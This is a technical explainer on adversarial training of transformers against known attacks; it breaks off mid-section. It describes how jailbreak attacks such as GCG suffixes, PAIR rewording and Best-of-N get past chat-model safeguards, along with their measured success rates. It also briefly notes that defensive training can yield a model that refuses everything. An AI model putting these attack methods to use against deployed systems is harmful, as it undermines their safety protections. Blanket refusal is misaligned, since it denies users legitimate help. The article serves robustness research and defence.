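# Adversarial training and robustness to known attacks in transformer models

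## What does it mean to be robust to a fixed set of attacks?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it to handle them correctly, and then repeat the search on the updated model. The method developed mainly through work on image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers now also apply it to transformers, the family of neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer-based spam filter may recognise a fraudulent email but let it through when the sender adds a few meaningless words to the end. A chat model may refuse a dangerous request but answer a reworded version of it.

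Many attacks are public, often with code, so a defender can list them and test whether a model resists every one. How much passing means depends on details that robustness reports often leave vague, above all the effort allowed for each attack and the method for combining failures across the list.

### From text to activations

A transformer works on vectors, so the text has to become vectors first. In the standard account, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives in pseudocode, a preliminary step cuts the text into tokens, usually fragments of words, from a finite vocabulary V. The model stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds to it a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the token's embedding:

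$$e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and the two matrices hold the token vectors and the position vectors. Real text can produce only finitely many embeddings at a given position, but the space around them is continuous. Relaxed attacks use this continuity to change vectors inside the model directly, which is much easier to compute than a search over text.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In an attention layer the model computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ for every position t in the context. The output is a weighted average of the values:

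$$\tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query. The second formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. If an attacker appends a token whose key matches the query well, that token takes weight away from all the others, which is one way for a short addition to disturb the reading of a long text. Vectors that the model computes between input and output are its activations. At the end a text-generating transformer turns the last of them into a probability for each possible next token, while a classifier turns them into a score for each class. The two are close relatives: Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, made spam filters and other classifiers out of ordinary language models by replacing the final component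 and training a little further.

### Attacks, perturbation sets and budgets

An attack is a procedure with a stated budget that changes an input to make the model fail. The perturbation set of an input contains all the changed versions that the attacker may use. An attack is one method of searching this set, and it may well miss inputs in it that make the model fail.

*MixAT* (2025) uses one notation for the common perturbation sets for language models. If the attacker may append k tokens to a prompt x, the set is $x \oplus V^k$, the prompt followed by any sequence of k tokens. If the attacker may reword the prompt, the set is R(x), all rephrasings of x. For an attack on embeddings, the set is a ball $B(x, \epsilon)$, every point within distance ε of the original embeddings. The first set is finite but too large to search exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$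 ten-token suffixes.

The experiments repeatedly use five families of attack on language models. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) uses the model's gradients to improve a suffix by replacing one token at a time. BEAST builds a suffix token by token with a beam search, which keeps only the few most promising candidates at each step. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's replies. Best-of-N tries random variations of a prompt until one works or the budget runs out. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to sample prompts that would fit a given harmful answer.

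A test needs a threat model as well as an attack from this list. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks every defence to come with one, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model and its defences ("white-box") to no access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also separates limits on how the input may be changed from the computing effort the attacker uses. An experiment on images shows why effort should be stated separately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits against one gradient-based attack, keeping the limit on pixel changes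 the same throughout. The model classified 93.2% of the digits correctly when the attack used 40 search steps from a single starting point, and 89.3% when it used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

For language models the number of attempts can matter far more than that, because a chat model usually samples its answers at random. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then K attempts succeed at least once with probability

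$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, though the attack itself has not improved. A success rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the number of attempts is reported with it. The formula assumes a fixed p, so it does not describe attacks that adapt after failed attempts, but it explains some odd comparisons in the literature. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The new attack had kept the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, while GCG had received only one. They also sent one set of plain requests, with no attack applied, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of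 the requests drew at least one response that their judge counted as harmful.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, classes a test of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and argues that it cannot support claims about an attacker who knows the defence or can try again. A list of known attacks can avoid this weakness, since GCG and PAIR both adapt to the model being tested. But the list fixes the attack procedures, and a real attacker can change them.

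### One attack, a list of attacks, a whole perturbation set

Calling a model "robust" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the model resists one attack at one budget. A stronger claim is that it resists every attack on a fixed list, each at its own budget. The strongest is that no input in a stated perturbation set makes it fail, including inputs that known attacks don't find.

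Experiments can settle the first two claims, up to sampling error. They can refute the claim about a whole perturbation set but seldom establish it, because a search that finds no successful attack may have been a poor search. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives an example. Against one defended image classifier, a gradient-based attack left 89.48% of test images correctly classified, while a variant with the same limit on pixel changes but a different measure of progress left 0%. Ruling out missed attacks requires a certificate, a proof that no change within the set alters the model's answer on a given input.

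A model that resists every attack in a perturbation set is guaranteed to resist a fixed list of attacks only if the set contains every attack on the list. For example, a proof that a model resists all ten-token suffixes would not cover PAIR, which rewrites the request.

A known attack is any attack in the defender's fixed set, whether or not the model trained on it. A held-out attack is one the defender uses only for testing, as a stand-in for attacks nobody has seen. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of tested cases in which an attack makes the model fail. The success rate over the set is the share of tested cases in which at least one attack in the set makes the model fail.

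Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 inputs right before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 95%. Attack A flips 5 of these 95 to a wrong answer, and attack B flips 10. The number of inputs that survive both attacks depends on how many inputs both attacks flip. If both flip the same k inputs, 80 + k survive, which ranges from 80 when the attacks flip entirely different inputs to 85 when B's ten include all of A's five.

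| | B flips everything that A flips | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs flipped by at least one attack | 10 | 15 |
| Inputs still right under both attacks | 85 | 80 |
| Success rate over the set, out of 95 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Errors under the worse attack, out of 100 | 15% | 20% |

The last two rows differ because they have different denominators. Howe and colleagues count success only on inputs that the model got right before the attack, since other mistakes might reflect a lack of ability rather than the attack. This matters on hard tasks. Their smallest model had a clean accuracy of 98.0% on spam but 60.9% on judging which of two chat replies is more helpful, so it got nearly two in five inputs wrong on the second task without any attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, count errors over all inputs. For several perturbation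 sets, they define both the average of the error rates and the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst set for each input. In the example, the errors are 10% under A and 15% under B, so the average is 12.5%, while the error rate against the adversary is between 15% and 20%. The adversary's rate is never lower than the average, and it is the one that matters for security, since a real attacker needs only one attack to work.

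The same reasoning gives bounds for a longer list of attacks. If all attacks face the same cases, the success rate over the set is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger). The exact rate has to be measured. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) tests GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, plain repeated requests and inpainting on 100 harmful behaviours. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the paper's own defence, the single rates were 8, 8, 0, 2 and 32%. The rate over the set therefore had to be between 32% and 50%, and it was 36%. For a defended Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the single rates were 5, 0, 2, 1 and 14%, and the rate over the set was 18%. Against a Llama model with an older defence, inpainting alone succeeded on 88% of the behaviours, and the other four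 attacks added nothing to that rate. In these cases the strongest attack accounts for most of the total, so a defender learns more from adding one strong attack to the list than from adding several weak ones.

A model that resists one attack can be much less robust to a list of attacks. *MixAT* reports results for R2D2, a defence that trains a chat model on GCG suffixes. GCG never succeeded against the resulting model, but an attack that rewords requests to make them persuasive succeeded in 65% of cases, and at least one attack on the list succeeded in 77.5%.

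### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues set the goal higher than any list. They wanted a guarantee over a whole perturbation set, in contrast to defending "only against specific known attacks", and they wrote it as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, (x, y) is an input with its correct answer, D is the distribution of such pairs, S is the set of permitted changes δ, and the loss L is large when the model does badly. In the inner maximum, an attacker finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights, while in the outer minimum the defender chooses weights for which even that change does little harm.

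Training alternates between the inner maximization and the outer minimization. For each batch of examples, an attack searches S for inputs with high loss. The training algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss at those inputs and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The search starts again for the next batch because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure by showing that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss is not smooth everywhere and the search only approximates the maximum. Even so, the worst-case loss that the search could find fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

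If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough loss on an example would mean that no permitted change makes the model fail on it. What the search actually returns is some permitted change whose loss is at most the maximum:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{found}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the inputs its attack finds, but the worst-case loss over the whole perturbation set may stay where it was. Mądry and colleagues found this when they trained networks with a one-step search and allowed large perturbations. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of inputs that the one-step search produces, but showed no robustness to a search of many steps. Adversarial training aims at robustness to the whole perturbation set, but it directly produces resistance only to the attack used in training, and anything broader needs separate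 evidence.

### History

Adversarial training was used on image classifiers several years before it was used on language models. Early experiments mixed adversarial images into the training data, but each image took a lot of computation to produce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method practical with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and shifts every pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits attacked in this way, adversarial training cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back inside the permitted set whenever it leaves. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, labelled 87.3% of clean images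 correctly and 45.8% under their 20-step attack. The 2020 evaluation with a diverse set of attacks retested a model from this work and measured 44.04% accuracy under attack, compared with the published 47.04%. Of the 49 defended models in that evaluation, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below their published figures, and 8 of those scored more than 30 points below.

### Classifiers and chat models have different goals

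A classifier is robust if its label does not change when an attacker alters the input. This definition assumes that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, since otherwise the model should change its answer. Howe and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Two of their tasks guarantee it by construction, and for the others they checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand. The perturbation set for a classifier should therefore contain only changes that preserve the correct label.

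Attackers of chat models are free to change the meaning of the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe the aim as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. The natural perturbation set is therefore every sequence of tokens that fits into the model's input. No training run can cover that set, so each method uses a smaller one, such as suffixes or balls around embeddings, in the hope that it represents the rest.

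The attacker's objective changes as well. An attack on a classifier can simply lower the probability of the right label, because any wrong label counts as a success. If an attack merely lowered the probability of a refusal, the chat model might produce something harmless or meaningless instead. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, accordingly have the inner search aim at a particular harmful answer ŷ and look for the change δ that makes it most likely. The outer step then minimises

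$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

averaged over the training data, where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The first term makes a safe answer y more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$. It looks like an afterthought, but the researchers who introduced this loss found that without the third term training could produce a model that refuses everything.

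A chat model that refuses every request would meet the safety goal perfectly. A classifier that gives every input the same label would likewise have an attack success rate of zero, since no attack can change its answer. Because robustness is easy to get if nothing else matters, an attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it. For chat models, the equivalent of clean accuracy is benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers rather than refuses.

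Attack success is also harder to measure on chat models. A program can check whether a label changed, but deciding whether a reply is harmful requires a judge, usually another language model or a list of typical refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues applied several judges to attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the replies were. On one of the three models they tested, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

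Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail on half of the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. False alarms do more damage when the list of attacks is long, since a single false alarm marks a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, five attacks that all fail will still have a measured success rate of about 23% as a set.

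## How well do small transformers resist an attack they were trained on?

This question is easiest to study in classifiers, because testing them requires no judge and they take little enough compute to train repeatedly at many sizes. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from Pythia, a family of ten open language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5, a stronger family, with adversarial training on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Even the largest model in these experiments is small compared with current chat models.

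The six tasks are recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two assistant conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The Qwen models did only the first four.

Each model first learned its task from 20,000 ordinary examples. After this training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. GCG, with a ten-token suffix, fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no visible difference.

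### The training loop

The researchers then trained the models further in rounds. In each round they

1. attacked a random subset of the training examples, with the current model as the target, and added 200 attacked examples to a pool that was empty at the start;
2. drew 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean ones;
3. trained the model on these 1,000 examples and saved a copy for testing.

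The first round mixes 200 attacked examples with 800 clean ones, and from the fourth round on, each round uses 800 attacked and 200 clean. After that, the pool holds more attacked examples than one round can use. Each is ranked by its loss and by how recent it is, and its chance of being drawn is proportional to $e^{0.005r}$, where r is the average of the two ranks. An example whose average rank is 140 higher is about twice as likely to be drawn. Training therefore uses mostly recent and difficult suffixes, but it also includes some that worked against earlier versions of the model.

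This procedure approximates the min-max problem with less computation. Mądry and colleagues searched for new attacks on every batch, whereas most of the attacked examples here were generated in earlier rounds, against older weights. As the model became harder to attack, GCG's search was lengthened from 8 steps per example at the start of training to 64 at the end. With a fixed number of steps, it would soon have found almost no successful attacks. The largest Pythia models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so that each size used a similar amount of computation.

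### Success against GCG

On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. Each test ran a new GCG search against the trained model instead of reusing old suffixes, and in tests of the early rounds the search ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. So the models had learned something about GCG suffixes in general, at least when those suffixes come at the end of the text.

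All the Pythia models kept or improved their accuracy on clean examples during training on GCG. The validation set had 500 examples, so a loss much smaller than one percentage point, or five examples, would be hard to detect. The result is less surprising because every round included at least 200 clean examples of the task used to measure accuracy, and a spam filter, unlike a chat model, has no other abilities to lose.

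Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given success rate, but they still needed more computation because each round takes more on a larger model. Training did not widen the robustness gap between sizes, though large models that were more robust at the start kept their lead.

A rate below 5% holds only for a given number of search steps. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, against trained and untrained models alike, and they fitted the relation with straight lines on a scale of log-odds. If κ is the attacker's computation and ρ the success rate, then

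$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

With a = 1, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the odds of success by ten. An attack that succeeds on 1% of inputs would succeed on about 9% with ten times the computation and on about 50% with a hundred times. Adversarial training shifts or flattens this curve, but more computation still raises the odds of success at every point along it.

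### Other attacks and other positions

Models of every size that were trained only on GCG also resisted BEAST, and their resistance was still improving when training ended. BEAST was held out of training, but it closely resembles GCG, since both append tokens to the end of the text (25 for BEAST in these tests). It was also the weaker attack, because the researchers ran it with a shorter suffix and a narrower search than its inventors had used.

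Training on a weak attack transferred poorly to a strong one. Some models were trained on RandomToken, which tries random ten-token suffixes until one works. This lowered the success rate of GCG, the stronger attack, from above 95% to below 75% in small models, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models start out so fragile that they benefit from learning roughly that odd suffixes exist, while larger models have already learned this and need harder examples.

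The most informative test moved the string. The researchers let GCG insert its ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. On spam, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness against this attack, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. On the harder task of judging harmlessness, the smallest Qwen model failed to transfer its robustness, although it managed on spam. When GCG placed its string at the front of the text, no Pythia model of any size resisted reliably. (The attack at the front is expensive to compute, so that result comes from a single training run per model.)

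The prefix attack uses the same search algorithm and number of tokens as the suffix attack used in training, and differs only in position. A defender who trained on GCG and listed it as a known attack without specifying the position would therefore overestimate the model's robustness. The models probably learned partly to discount the end of the text, which would protect against any suffix but not against a prefix. This explanation would also account for the good transfer to BEAST, though the experiment does not test it directly.

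### The attacker's computation and the defender's

Attackers and defenders both do better with more computation, so Howe and colleagues asked who gains more when both increase their spending. They measured the computation D that went into adversarial training, and the computation A that GCG then needed on one input to reach a success rate of 2%. With both on logarithmic scales, the points for a given model lie roughly on a straight line. If its slope is s, then

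$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. All the measured slopes were below 1. The table uses an illustrative slope of 0.5, which does not come from the experiments.

| Defender multiplies computation by | Attacker must multiply by (slope 1) | Attacker must multiply by (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
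| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

At a slope of 0.5, if both sides double their compute, the attacker has more than it needs to maintain a 2% success rate, so the rate rises. This is what Howe and colleagues mean by saying that the attacker has the advantage at every model size they studied.

The slope compares rates of growth and doesn't measure the total computation each side uses. The defender uses D once, while the attacker uses A for every input. In one of the spam experiments, adversarial training took 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training. It reduced the success rate of an attack that used 0.0001% of the original training computation per email from half to less than 10%. The defence therefore used about as much computation as attacking ten emails. An attacker who needs only one success can still keep trying, but a spammer who wants to get a million different messages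 through would need far more computation than the defender.

For larger models the whole line is higher, so the attacker needs more computation for the same amount of adversarial training. If this continues, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend. This prediction extrapolates from models of up to 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker uses the attack from training. The slopes were worse for the defender against a string inserted late in the text, or against BEAST. Howe and colleagues also point out that GCG uses a lot of computation to find training examples, and that a search over vectors inside the model, which needs less, might improve the defender's slope.

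### Human attackers and the injury filter

Three years earlier, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried adversarial training against human attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and a filter had to reject every continuation in which a character came to harm. Attackers could write any story they liked, so the defence could not be limited to a small set of perturbations. Human contractors did all the labelling because no program could decide whether a sentence implied an injury.

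The filter was DeBERTa-v3-large, a transformer with 304 million parameters, which the team first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of stories. Three rounds of attacks followed:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but got a low injury score from the filter. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that the filter still let through, which gave 12,514 more.
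- Contractors rewrote stories with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This round added 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far. Each attacked example replaced an ordinary one, so every filter had the same number of training examples and the differences between filters reflect the kind of data.

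To measure robustness, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to find a story that got past the filter.

| | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Performance on ordinary stories stayed the same. The original and final filters each missed two injuries in a fresh sample of 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. With so few misses, the comparison could not have detected even a doubling of the miss rate. Both filters also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, because the team had set a very strict threshold. Human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Rejections did little harm in this system because the language model could try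 another sentence, but that rejection rate would be unacceptable in a filter that judged people's own messages.

Doubling the attackers' time is arguably a small gain. The tool alone cut that time by about as much as the training had raised it. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final filter, only six more than a contractor without it had needed against the original. The doubling also took a lot of work. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 rewrites in the last round come to more than 1,000 hours, and examples against the improved filter take twice as long to find. If another ten rounds each doubled the time again, an attacker with the tool would need about 440 hours per failure. That would be a real barrier, but the study gives no reason to expect further rounds to keep doubling the time.

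Redwood Research's project fell short of its original aim. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective from September 2022, describes that aim as building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. The team thought success would have been the first case of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

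The failures that contractors found in the final filter seemed milder than those in earlier filters. One researcher, who did not know which filter each story had got past, rated ten stories per filter for the severity and clarity of the injury, and the ratings fell over the rounds. But team members who attacked the filters using different tricks from the contractors still found stories with direct injuries. Stories that got past the final filter also got past the earlier ones nearly as often, so training had mostly left old weaknesses in place and had not created new ones. The filter was also small, and a few thousand rewrites is not much data for a task that requires understanding every way a person can get hurt. Howe and colleagues later found that larger models need fewer rounds, which gives some support to the idea that the same effort would achieve more today.

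The contrast with GCG probably has more to do with the attackers than with the defence. GCG controls only ten tokens at the end of an email, so the filter has a narrow range of attacks to learn. People who may write anything can switch to a different kind of story once the filter has learned the old one.

### What theory proves about very small transformers

Mathematical work on adversarial training mostly concerns linear transformers, which omit the softmax in the attention layer. These models perform in-context learning. The prompt contains example inputs with their answers, followed by a query, and the model must infer the rule from those examples without changing its weights.

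Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, showed how fragile such a model is without adversarial training. Their task is linear regression, where every answer is $y = w^\top x$ with a new w for each prompt. After ordinary training, a one-layer linear transformer predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_{\text{query}}$$

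where A is a fixed matrix and M the number of examples. This is an average, and one extreme value can move an average anywhere. Suppose that x is a single number, A = 1, and all 40 examples and the query have x = 1, with y = 2 in each example. The model predicts 2. If an attacker changes one of the 40 answers to 322, it predicts 10. The theorem covers the general case: by replacing a single example, an attacker can force any prediction with probability 1, at any point during training.

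Deeper transformers can learn to resist attacks better. Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer models in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts in which an attacker had altered up to three of the 40 examples. This training also made the models much more resistant to attacks on seven examples, especially when the attacker changed the inputs rather than the answers. Adversarial training for 100,000 steps after ordinary training worked about as well as adversarial training from scratch for 500,000. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell very slightly with training against attacks on inputs and moderately with training against attacks on answers.

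Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied whether a model can learn robustness once and then apply it to new tasks. They used a one-layer linear transformer for classification. The examples in the prompt are clean, and the attacker may shift every feature of the query by up to ε. Each training task has one strong feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1), and d − 1 weak features, which have the same sign as the label but a random size between 0 and λ, with λ below 1. For certain values of ε, they derived the best weights exactly, with every weight restricted to between 0 and 1.

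With ε = 0, the best model in effect adds up all the features of the query, so many weak features can outweigh the strong one, and the attacker can flip all the weak ones. With ε = (1 + (d − 1)λ/2)/d, the best model multiplies each feature by how well that feature matched the labels in the prompt. A feature of typical size α then contributes about α² instead of α, so strong features count for much more relative to weak ones. On a new task with strong features of size α, weak ones of size β and an attack of about size β, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable once there are more than roughly α/β weak features for each strong one, while the adversarially trained model stays robust up to roughly (α/β)². If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, the limits are about 20 and 400, leaving aside constant factors.

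When the attack used in training exceeds a certain strength ε, the best weights are all zero, and the model outputs zero for every query. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 features, this happens at ε of about 0.08. A simple rule, taking the sign of the largest feature, would withstand shifts of up to 0.5 on the training tasks, but one linear layer cannot represent it.

The theorems of Kumano and colleagues have a further weakness: they bound the average of the label times the model's output, and that average can be positive while the model gets many individual queries wrong. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, removed this weakness and allowed several layers. The inputs of each class now follow a normal distribution with mean ±μ and covariance Σ, and each task rotates the data in a different way. The attacker may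 move the query by a distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which has to be smaller than the length of μ. The best possible classifier under attack then uses the weights

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

up to the rotation, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with ε. Take two features with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. Without an attack the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier leans on the second feature, which is small but very regular. An attacker who can move the query by 0.51 would push the average score for the correct class from 2 to about −3.1. For an attack of this size τ is 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.1, and the average score falls only from 0.51 to 0.25.

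Kumano proved that adversarial training finds this classifier for tasks the model has never seen, provided that training reaches the best weights within a fixed bound and the model has enough layers for the structure of Σ and μ. With T training tasks and N examples in the prompt, the error rate under attack exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \frac{1}{N}$$

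Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data, except in special cases such as uncorrelated features with equal variance.

Both theoretical studies include tests in which the model has to tell apart two classes of photographs or drawings. The 2025 study used its one-layer model on pairs of classes from familiar collections. The 2026 study used a six-layer model with the usual softmax and tested it on classes that were not in the training data.

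| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Kumano and colleagues) | 94 | 4 | 93 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 (Kumano and colleagues) | 68 | 21 | 64 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (Kumano) | 77.4 | 27.6 | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 (Kumano) | 78.0 | 23.8 | 74.6 | 62.4 |

The gains in robustness are large, but so is the loss of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The tasks are the new part of these results. The theorems cover the same attack in training and testing, a shift of the query within a fixed distance, so they give no evidence that resistance to one attack extends to a different one.

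### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, did vary the attack, though only in length. In their theory a one-layer linear transformer again does linear regression from N clean examples. The attacker appends M more examples and may move the input of each by a distance of up to ε, leaving the answers correct. The worst-case loss was too hard to analyse, so the researchers studied training on a simpler function that is never smaller than it. If training starts from suitable weights, it ends with a model that depends on

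$$(\Gamma\Lambda + \epsilon^2\psi I)^{-1}\Lambda, \qquad \psi = \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs and Γ is close to Λ for long prompts. As in Kumano's classifier, the attack adds a multiple of the identity matrix before the inversion, which shrinks the weights on directions with little variance. Here the multiple grows with the length of the suffix.

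If the training suffix has length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the attacker's has length $M_{\text{test}}$, the worst-case error is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

This assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the clean prompt and that ε grows like $\sqrt d$. The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows like the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. A defender facing suffixes four times as long would only need to train on suffixes twice as long.

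The formula is a weak upper limit on the error. Before simplification it is always larger than 2Tr(Λ), while a model that answered zero to every query would have an error of Tr(Λ)/2. So the theorem does not show that the trained model performs well under attack. It does show how this limit changes with the two lengths, but the true error might change differently.

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. In all five, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the suffix length in the attack and $M_{\text{train}}$ the suffix length in training, with correlations above 0.7. This supports the square root only loosely, because other formulas in which success rises with the attack length and falls with the training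 length might fit about as well. Whatever the exact formula, training on 20 tokens cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. Training one of the models, Vicuna, on 20 tokens took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

Training on longer suffixes did not help against every attack. PAIR, which rewords the request and adds no suffix, succeeded against Vicuna in 84% of cases before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

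## Can training on continuous perturbations replace training on attacked text?

Most of the computation in adversarial training on text goes into finding the attacks. *HarmBench* (2024), the benchmark of harmful requests that introduced the R2D2 defence, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on one A100 GPU to build a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

The search is slow because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix. The model's gradient estimates how each change would affect the loss, but the estimate is accurate only close to the current embedding, and other tokens usually lie further away. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, runs the model on each one (512 per step in R2D2), keeps the best and repeats the process.

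An attack on embeddings avoids all this checking. It moves every vector in the prompt a short way in the direction that raises the loss. One forward and one backward pass give that direction for all positions.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this idea to text. They shifted the embeddings s of a text with label y by

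$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

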